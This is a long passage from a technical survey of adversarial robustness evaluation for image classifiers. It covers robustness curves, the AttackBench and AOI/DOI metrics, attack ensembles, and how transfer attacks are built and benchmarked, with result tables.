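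RobustBench's own data clearly support the "not sufficient" half of the claim. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. But adversarial training helps on average across all corruption types, and one of the strongest ℓ∞ models averages 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network.

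## Measuring robustness across all perturbation sizes

RobustBench compares models at one perturbation budget per norm, but their ranking can change with the budget. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while model B keeps 50% and 35%. A is 10 points more accurate than B at the smaller budget but 15 points less accurate at the larger one, and testing at only one of these budgets would miss the reversal.

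The ranking of real models can also change with perturbation size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, ran PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives each network's accuracy (%) under attack at three ℓ∞ budgets. The robust loss is a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, and margin regularisation pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

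| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at a perturbation size of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Over that range, it goes from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind. It is also one point behind the last method in the table at 8/255, but that difference means little.

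Testing at a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single budget.

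A fixed test budget can also distort training. When Risse and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images, both plots changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundary just past the budget that would later be tested, which improves the score without making the model much more robust in general.

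### From distances to a curve

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines the curve in terms of error instead of accuracy, so it rises as the budget grows.

A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve from one run per image. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest change it finds for image i, with dᵢ = 0 for an image the model already gets wrong, then

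ρ(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which dᵢ > ε.

Suppose an attack on five images finds distances of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 6, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 1, 20% at 3 and zero at 6. An attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, would need a new run for each point on the curve, or a separate search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. It must eventually do so, because an attacker who can change the image by any amount can replace it with one from another class.

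The area under the curve equals the average distance. An image with distance 3 adds one fifth to the height of the curve from 0 to 3, and therefore 3/5 to its area. Adding up all five images gives (0 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 6)/5 = 2.6. A stronger attack finds shorter distances, which makes the area smaller.

The shape of the curve can depend on the norm, but not for a linear classifier, where the distances in any two norms differ by a constant factor. In the earlier example with w = (1, −2, 3), an input with a score of 0.5 is 0.083 from the boundary in ℓ∞, 0.134 in ℓ2 and 0.167 in ℓ1. Every other input has distances in the same proportions, so changing the norm only stretches the curve. Göpfert and colleagues show that the curve's shape does change with the norm when the boundary is a parabola. They placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it, so accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a single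 budget under ℓ2 attack but falls in several steps under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

### AttackBench

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks to find out which attacks produce the most accurate curves. They took the code from six public libraries and the attacks' designers. They tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some with defences and some without.

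AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 queries per image. It counts a forward pass and a backward pass as one query each, so the limit allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counts every pass. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which ends the search without crashing the code. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some implementations return only the last one they tried.

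AttackBench adds a search over ε for fixed-budget attacks like APGD. It runs the attack at a starting ε, then doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it bisects between them. The search uses ten runs in total, which share the 2,000 queries.

AttackBench then takes the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. The curve from these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robustness that the whole pool can give. Each attack gets a score for how close its own curve comes to the frontier. A raw area would not work as a score, because, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out, the area also depends on the model's accuracy on unchanged images. The formula they use allows for this:

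AOI = ( ρ(0) · E − area under the attack's curve ) / ( ρ(0) · E − area under the frontier )

AOI stands for Attack Optimality Index, a later name for what AttackBench called local optimality. E is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and both areas are measured from 0 to E. An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier at every budget in this range and 0 if it finds no adversarial examples within E. Its overall score is the average over the models.

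If a second attack on the same five images finds distances of 0, 2, 2, 5 and 4, the shortest distances found by either attack are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so E = 4 and the frontier has an area of 2. The first attack's area is (0 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2.2, with its last distance capped at 4. Its AOI is (3.2 − 2.2)/(3.2 − 2) = 0.83, and the second attack's is 0.67.

One unusually robust image can push all the scores towards 1. If both attacks had needed a change of 20 on the last image, E would be 20 and the scores would be 0.98 and 0.94, although the attacks did no better on the other four images. A gap of one point in AOI can therefore matter more than it seems.

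The table lists the best attacks in AttackBench, with their average scores on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) shrinks its perturbation budget when it succeeds and expands it when it fails. DDN adjusts the direction and size of the perturbation separately, while PDPGD balances fooling the model against keeping the perturbation small. σ-zero is a gradient attack designed for the ℓ0 norm.

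| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Next on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | Targeted APGD |

APGD does well even though its designers built it for a fixed budget. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the winners uses a constant step size. No attack reached 100% on average, so each missed smaller perturbations that another found.

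The same attack could perform very differently in different libraries. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its designers' code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the designers' code runs it once, so the ART version used up its queries before it could test small budgets. On ImageNet, the designers' code scored lower than the version in another library, AdvLib, with 36.2% against 95.9% in ℓ2 and 39.1% against 97% in ℓ∞. Cinà and colleagues note that the designers' code used cross-entropy there and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

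These gaps come from running each library with its default settings and a strict query limit. A user could probably close much of the ART gap by changing one number, but someone who ran the defaults without checking them could easily report a model as far more robust than it is.

### Dividing queries among several attacks

Since no attack finds the smallest change every time, combining several should give a lower curve. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide a limited number of queries among attacks. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that adjusts its budget during a single run. Most can restart from five random points, and all can also target each of the nine most likely wrong labels.

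There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each possible run, consider raising its allowance to a higher level, from 100 up to 1,000 queries.
3. Calculate how much each increase would raise the average AOI per added query, and make the best one.
4. Repeat until no further increase fits the total or improves the average.

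If 200 queries on one attack would add 3 points and 1,000 on another would add 8, the algorithm chooses the first, because it gains 0.015 points per query instead of 0.008. The algorithm can give queries to a restart of an attack only if it has already given some to that attack's basic run.

The algorithm produced ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later. For ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries for FMN and 3,200 for the new version of APGD. The ℓ2 ensembles don't include DDN, although it had the highest ℓ2 score in AttackBench. The algorithm selects attacks by how much they add to the others, and DDN may mostly find perturbations that the other attacks also find.

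Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others (8 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet), with 1,000 images for each. The average AOI on the new models was within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17, so the division of queries was not tailored to particular models, at least among defences of these kinds.

### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack reports whether an image withstands attack at one perturbation budget, but not how far the image is from the decision boundary. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines to draw a curve. The table shows the number of held-out models, out of 13, on which the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack. The first three result columns use AOI, which covers the whole curve, and the last two compare robust accuracy at the single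 budget usually used with AutoAttack.

| Norm | Curve, 4,000 queries | Curve, 8,000 | Curve, 12,000 | Usual budget, 12,000 | Average difference in accuracy, usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles have a clear advantage in ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the largest ensemble left 15.5%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for nearly 5% of the images. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the usual budget, by an average of about 2 images in 1,000. Scionis and colleagues' results therefore give little reason to replace it for the main RobustBench ranking.

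Comparing whole curves somewhat favours the ensembles. The frontier is built only from their own pool, so it leaves out any smaller perturbation that AutoAttack finds. Joining AutoAttack's results with straight lines also overstates accuracy wherever the real curve falls below those lines. In ℓ∞, where most AOI differences are a few tenths of a point, these effects could decide which method comes out ahead.

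The number of queries needed depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. At the usual budget, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the held-out models, because it stops once it breaks an image. The largest ensemble always uses more queries than that, but it gives the whole curve, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each budget. Scionis and colleagues also tested ℓ0 attacks, which AutoAttack does not cover, and the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models.

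### How far rankings move with ε

Scionis and colleagues ranked all 30 models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking over the range of sizes. For ℓ∞ perturbations on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

Some changes in the models' ranking as the perturbation budget varies are unavoidable. When the budget is close to zero, the ranking is nearly the order of accuracy on unchanged images. At very large budgets, all the models have near-zero accuracy, so small differences can reorder them. Changes above the usual budget matter more to someone worried about an attacker stronger than the benchmark assumes. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Scionis and colleagues found just one pair of models whose order reversed only above that budget.

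### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with a defence frontier. For every image, they run the attack ensemble on all the models and keep the longest distance, which belongs to the model that was hardest to fool on that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

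Each area is an average distance, so a DOI of 60% means that the average change needed to fool the model is 60% as large as it would be for an ideal model as robust on every image as the best model in the set. The rankings barely depend on the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, all three ensembles produced the same ranking.

The DOI can rank two networks differently from accuracy at a single budget, even when the accuracy gap at that budget is large. For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks keeps 70.3% accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5, and a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together keeps 58.9%. But the second network has the higher DOI, 60.4% compared with 59.5%, because it keeps more accuracy at larger budgets. The first is still the better choice for an evaluator who cares only about changes up to 0.5.

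With the DOI, evaluators no longer have to choose a single budget, but they still have to choose a range, which can change the ranking. Suppose that model A from the start of this section has 90% accuracy on unchanged images and reaches zero at 12/255, while B starts at 80% and reaches zero at 16/255. With straight lines between the known points, B ranks higher, with an average distance of 5.7/255 against 5.0/255 for A. If the area stops at 8/255, A ranks higher, with 4.6/255 against 4.3/255. Scionis and colleagues compute the area up to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero, so the most robust image in the sample determines the range.

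Some of that range may have no practical meaning. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and keeping the same prediction is not useful when the object is no longer visible. Risse and colleagues argue that even with a full curve, someone has to judge which changes count as small for the data. Scionis and colleagues agree that the area under the curve doesn't show where a model is robust, and advise evaluators to look at the part of the curve that matters for their use.

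An evaluator can still use the curves to reject some new models with fewer queries. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower it further. This holds only for the ensemble in use, because a different attack might lower the established model's curve by more.

### Defences the pool was not built for

An AOI near 1 shows that an attack did almost as well as the best combination of attacks in the pool. If all the attacks fail for the same reason, they produce similar curves and get high scores even though the frontier is far above the model's true robustness. Adding a better attack later would lower the frontier and all the old scores.

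The pools behind both frontiers contain only gradient-based attacks. AttackBench's CIFAR-10 models include a k-winners-take-all network, a type of defence on which the gradient-free Square Attack had beaten every gradient attack in AutoAttack. A high AOI on that network would be a poor guide to the network's robustness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not reliably evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients or contain steps without a derivative, and they suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

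The 13 held-out models don't test this weakness well. Scionis and colleagues drew all 30 models from existing collections and split them at random within each dataset, so the held-out defences mostly resemble the ones used to build the ensembles. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that attacks tuned on existing defences may work poorly or fail on a new one. An ensemble with a fixed division of queries has the same problem, so a new kind of defence still needs an adaptive attack. The result of that attack can also go into the frontier, since the method only needs a distance for each image.

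## How transfer attacks are built

A transfer attack runs the same kind of gradient search as a white-box attack, but on a surrogate model, which may have a different architecture from the target. The attacker never queries the target during the search, so they can't tell whether the image is getting closer to fooling it.

Experiments usually give the attacker some information about the target. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows the target's training data but not its architecture, its weights or how it prepares images. Resizing and cropping the images as each target normally would raised the targets' average accuracy under a simple attack slightly, from 86.16% to 87.79%.

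### Why adversarial examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by the angle between two gradients. Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. An ℓ2 attacker who sees only the surrogate moves the image a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance,

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos(g, ĝ)

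where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose g = (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε = 0.1. A white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with the target, so the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.48. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0, and the attack achieves nothing. The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't matter, but the length of the target's does, so a target with large input gradients is more exposed to every surrogate.

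Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. They trained surrogates and targets on separate data. The better a surrogate's gradient matched the target's, the closer the transferred attack's error rate came to that of a white-box attack. An attacker can't choose a surrogate by measuring this match, because that requires the target's gradient.

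The formula also does not explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that different networks learn the same non-robust features from the data. These are patterns that help predict the labels of ordinary images, but that a small perturbation can change so that they indicate a wrong label.

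To test whether such features are real properties of the data, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when every image of a class received the same wrong label. Ordinary training gave 95.3%. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered images.

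Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the images with consistently wrong labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images. This result fits the shared-feature explanation, though five architectures are a small sample. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from them. So shared features can account for transfer, but some adversarial examples depend on quirks of a single network.

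Smoothness is a third explanation. Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying how strongly training penalised large weights. On the digits, the simple version was the better surrogate for every type. Retraining a complex model on a different sample of the same data changes its loss a lot, so an attack may reach a maximum of the loss that exists only in that surrogate. Surrogates with a more variable loss did transfer worse, while cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference. These comparisons hold only within one type of model, and the largest network used as a surrogate in the digit tests had two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

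Adversarially trained surrogates complicate the second explanation. If non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, a robust network should make a poor surrogate, because it relies on them less. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that examples computed on robust networks actually transfer better than those computed on standard ones, and attributes this to robust features being more universal across networks. Smoothness would also explain the result, since adversarial training tends to make the loss less sensitive to small changes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

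The three explanations are compatible. Networks that share features should have similar gradients, and a smoother surrogate makes the shared part of those gradients easier to find. Most transfer attacks are designed to keep the search from overfitting to the surrogate.

### Six classes of attack

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort more than a hundred attacks into six classes. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who trained one of the leading RobustBench models.) The boundaries between classes are partly subjective. Li and colleagues use four classes, and *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) uses five.

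**Gradients.** The usual starting point is I-FGSM, which is PGD started from the original image. MI-FGSM adds momentum by keeping a running total of past gradients:

g⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = μ g⁽ᵏ⁾ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(g⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) )

Here ∇ₓL is the surrogate's gradient at x⁽ᵏ⁾, μ sets how much earlier gradients count, and η and P are the step size and projection, as in PGD. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives each new gradient the same total size. Suppose μ = 1 and one pixel's entries in the scaled gradient are 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01 over three steps. The running total goes from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.04 and stays positive, so the pixel gets brighter at every step, whereas I-FGSM would darken it at the third.

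Variance tuning also looks at random points near the current image. It takes the average gradient at those points, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the gradient in the MI-FGSM update. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give, the image's own gradient cancels:

∇L(x) + ( average of ∇L(x′) − ∇L(x) ) = average of ∇L(x′)

If a pixel's gradient is 0.5 at the current image but averages −0.2 over nearby images, the tuned gradient is −0.2, and the update lowers the pixel's value instead of raising it.

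**Input transformations.** The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) changes the image before each gradient computation. It might shrink a 224-pixel image to 200 pixels, place it at a random position on a blank 224-pixel background, and backpropagate through these changes to the original pixels. This favours perturbations that work at various sizes and positions. The method resembles Expectation over Transformation, but it is used to account for an unknown model rather than a random defence.

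**Feature-level objectives.** Some attacks target a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its final output. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) randomly masks parts of the image several times and averages the gradients with respect to the layer's features. It then uses these averages as weights and perturbs the image to lower the weighted sum of the features. If two features have weights 2 and −1 and values 3 and 1, the sum is 5, and a perturbation that changes the values to 1 and 2 reduces it to zero. The masking is meant to pick out features that belong to the object, which other networks probably use too.

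Some transfer attacks change the surrogate. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) leaves the forward pass alone but treats the derivative of ReLU functions as 1 on the backward pass. A ReLU with input −0.2 has a true derivative of 0, so it would normally block the gradient, but LinBP lets the gradient through. BPDA makes the same kind of substitution, but it needs to because the target has no usable derivative. Other attacks retrain the surrogate. For example, the Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes it so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in a class.

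**Ensembles of surrogates.** An attacker with several surrogates can average their losses and follow the gradient of the average. If two networks have gradients (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.8, 0.5), the average is (0.05, 0.45). The components for the first pixel have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so the average points mostly toward increasing the second pixel, which raises both losses. Other ensemble attacks average the logits or the probabilities. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so the More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes one network once and samples many slightly different versions of it.

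**Trained generators.** The attacker trains a second network to produce perturbations. In Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP), for example, the generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation. It is trained to push the surrogate's features for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. After training, the generator perturbs each new image in one pass, without a search.

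### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 images from a set made to match ImageNet, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. Untargeted attacks took 10 steps of 1.6/255. The undefended targets included three other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and four vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate them to one another.

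The table gives success rates in percent for several baselines and for the attack with the best published average in each class. An attack succeeds if the target mislabels the image, so the rate can include images that the target would have misclassified without the attack. ViT is the original vision transformer. The last column is the average over ViT and the other three transformers (PiT, Visformer and Swin). The surrogates in the ensembles were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3.

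| Class | Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | FGSM | 49.2 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Gradient | I-FGSM | 99.6 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Gradient | MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| Gradient | MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 99.6 | 31.9 | 46.7 |
| Gradient | MEF | 99.3 | 68.4 | 81.6 |
| Input transformation | DIM | 98.7 | 27.5 | 40.5 |
| Input transformation | OPS | 99.8 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
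| Feature objective | FIA | 98.0 | 12.6 | 24.7 |
| Feature objective | BFA | 98.4 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Changed surrogate | LinBP | 100.0 | 18.9 | 30.7 |
| Changed surrogate | DRA | 94.3 | 75.3 | 82.0 |
| Ensemble | Plain average | 99.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| Ensemble | MBA | 99.8 | 53.7 | 71.0 |
| Generator | LTP | 99.6 | 53.5 | 78.9 |

An attack's success on the surrogate barely predicts how well it transfers. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images but fooled ViT on only 7.5%. It also transferred worse than one-step FGSM, which fooled ResNet-50 on less than half of the images. I-FGSM transferred better to VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, but still fooled it on only 36.5% of images.

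OPS has the highest average success rate. It combines image transformations with random perturbations during the search, and its success rate on ViT is only 8 points lower than on VGG-16. MEF looks for a flat peak in the loss, where even the lowest loss among nearby images is high, so a slightly different network is likely to misclassify the image too. PGN, the runner-up among the gradient attacks, also looks for flat peaks. GNP does too, but its published average is 9 points below that of variance tuning, so aiming for flatness doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

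The published averages, unlike the last column of the table, include ResNet-50, which raises the figure for every attack that fits its surrogate well. The ensemble averages include all four surrogates. The generators are also harder to compare with the other classes because they apparently did not all use ResNet-50 as their surrogate. One of them, ADA, fooled VGG-16 on 89.4% of images but ResNet-50 on only 71.7%.

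### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones, even though Wang and colleagues allowed them 300 steps with the same budget. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack produced the chosen label.

| Attack | Original purpose | ResNet-50 | ViT | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T, input transformation | Untargeted | 100.0 | 41.5 | 73.7 |
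| M3D, generator | Targeted | 88.5 | 32.5 | 51.3 |
| Everywhere, input transformation | Targeted | 99.8 | 23.0 | 49.1 |
| CFM, feature mixing | Targeted | 99.1 | 21.6 | 42.4 |
| MBA, ensemble | Untargeted | 97.1 | 14.8 | 40.7 |
| SASD-WS, ensemble | Targeted | 90.5 | 18.3 | 38.0 |
| OPS, input transformation | Untargeted | 84.4 | 13.0 | 23.2 |
| SU, input transformation | Targeted | 100.0 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
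| BFA, feature objective | Untargeted | 24.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Plain ensemble | Untargeted | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The best untargeted attacks lost their lead. OPS fell from 94.8% on the transformers to 23.2%, and BFA fell from 73.5% to 3.7%. L2T, which learns at each step which transformations to combine, did far better than either.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, L2T scored higher on every undefended network than Everywhere, which fills the surrogate's input with small regions of the image. They nevertheless call Everywhere the best targeted input transformation. Three of the four transformations designed for targeted attacks had published averages of 8.7% to 21.9%, below the 23.8% of DeCoWA, an untargeted method that warps the image. Wang and colleagues still conclude that targeted designs generally beat untargeted ones. That advantage is clearer among feature-level attacks, where CFM averaged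 37.7% and the two untargeted methods averaged 1.6% and 4.3%.

### New attacks that lose to old ones

Many published improvements disappear when all the attacks run under the same conditions. In Wang and colleagues' results for gradient attacks, 10 of the 21 methods listed after variance tuning have a lower average score than variance tuning. Three of them, I-FGS²M, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, also score below MI-FGSM.

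Among input transformations, the older baseline is DEM, which extends DIM by averaging the gradients of several resized copies. Of the 15 methods listed after DEM, seven have a lower average and one ties with it. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to papers that left out relevant baselines. For instance, some papers compared input transformations only with gradient attacks, which are often weaker.

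An attack can rank low and still improve on the one it modifies. I-FGS²M, which gives larger gradient entries larger steps, averages 31.4%, below MI-FGSM's 38.3% but above the 27.7% of I-FGSM, which it modifies. The results are less favourable for interaction reduction (IR), which penalises a measure of how parts of the perturbation work together. It averages 36.9%, 1.4 points below MI-FGSM.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that ensembles should adjust each surrogate's weight or reconcile the surrogates' gradients instead of simply averaging them. Their evidence is weak, because only one of the four more elaborate methods they cite, AdaEA, averages higher than the plain ensemble, at 67.1% against 66.8%. SVRE, SMER and CWA average 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%.

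Unequal computation can make a method look better than it is. Variance tuning runs 20 backward passes at every step, so comparing it with an attack that runs one per step is unfair. Li and colleagues gave a plain attack the same number of passes, added random noise to the image each time, and averaged the gradients. They built similar baselines for IR and for TAIG, which follows gradients averaged along a path to the image. All three baselines beat the published methods. The result for variance tuning is not very surprising, because in Wang and colleagues' version of the formula the tuned gradient is itself an average over noisy copies.

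Li and colleagues also tested whether new methods still help when the attacker already has a good optimiser. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that every target classified correctly, a smaller budget of 8/255, and 100 steps. After trying many combinations of known techniques, they chose one that uses random noise, randomly dropped patches of the perturbation, resizing, shifting and a form of momentum. This combination cut the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 91.58% for I-FGSM, with each of ten networks used in turn as the surrogate.

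The table shows the effect of adding other methods to each optimiser, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Each figure is the average accuracy of nine targets, in percent, so lower means a stronger attack. NAA is a feature-level attack, and SGM takes more of the gradient from a ResNet's skip connections.

| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the combined optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79 | 35.70 |
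| FIA | 68.48 | 38.22 |
| NAA | 70.34 | 38.04 |
| SGM | 72.56 | 31.97 |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | 47.49 | 43.00 |
| DRA | 48.55 | 51.10 |
| MBA | 63.40 | 27.09 |

With I-FGSM, every method in the table looks like a large improvement. With the combined optimiser, only SGM and MBA still help, and the other four weaken the attack. The adversarially trained surrogate is one of those four, although it gives the best result with I-FGSM, so the finding that robust networks make better surrogates may hold mainly for simple attacks. DRA's high score in the 2026 benchmark may also depend on a simple attack, because Wang and colleagues ran most attacks that change the surrogate on top of MI-FGSM, which is much weaker than the combined optimiser.

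The combined optimiser also beat the generators. Using the same ResNet-152 surrogate, Li and colleagues found that the combination reduced target accuracy to 31.14%, while the best of seven generator methods reduced it to 52.91%. LTP was not among the seven, so its strong 2026 result has not been tested against a good optimiser.

The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of method. With SGM and the combined optimiser, the other networks averaged 28.80% accuracy on examples computed on ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, and 31.97% on examples computed on ResNet-50. Li and colleagues also found that ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, which share an architecture but were trained differently, differed considerably in how well they worked as surrogates. A benchmark that uses only one surrogate, as most of the 2026 comparisons do, could therefore rank the methods differently if it used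 another surrogate.

Wang and colleagues' comparison fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients an attack may compute at each step. They acknowledge that many recent attacks owe their strong results to averaging gradients over many copies of the image, and ask researchers to report in future papers how much computation their attacks use. Until someone compares OPS and MEF with simpler attacks given the same number of gradients, it remains unclear how much of their lead comes from their design and how much from extra computation.

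## Defended classifiers under transferred attacks

Wang and colleagues also ran their transfer attacks against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and most of the untargeted attacks had success rates of about 40%. Most of those successes were probably errors that the network makes without any attack, so the rates likely overstate how well the attacks, including the simplest ones, transfer to a defended model.

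### Errors that no attack caused

The table gives success rates in percent for six of the attacks, with ε = 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Undefended ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| FIA | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 60.9 |
| DRA | 75.3 | 70.8 |

I-FGSM's success rate includes errors made before the attack, which may partly explain why it appears five times as successful against the defended network as against the undefended one. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks misclassify many unchanged images. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured a 37% error rate on unchanged images for one such network in *PUBDEF*. The eight used as targets in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) averaged about 36%.

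If a target misclassifies a share b of the unchanged images and a share r of the attacked ones, and the attack corrects no earlier errors, then the attack caused errors on about (r − b)/(1 − b) of the images that the target had classified correctly. The error rate of the network in the table on unchanged images may not be 37%, but if it is, I-FGSM caused errors on only about 4% of the correctly classified images, OPS on 38% and DRA on 54%. OPS would then be about nine times as effective as I-FGSM, although its reported rate is only one and a half times as high.

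Targeted attacks mostly avoid this problem, because an image the network already misclassifies counts as a success only if the wrong label is the target. Of the 25 targeted attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on the same network, 24 succeeded on 0.3% of images or fewer. The exception, OPS, succeeded on 45.2%. That result needs an independent check, because OPS succeeded less often on all seven undefended networks other than its surrogate.

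### Stricter controls

A large budget causes a different problem. A change of 16/255 may damage an image so much that any model would struggle with it, and an error would then not show that the surrogate and the target share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, who are a separate team from the benchmark's, propose these controls:

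- Use a budget of 4/255 instead of 16/255.
- Test targeted attacks, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.
- Count only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.
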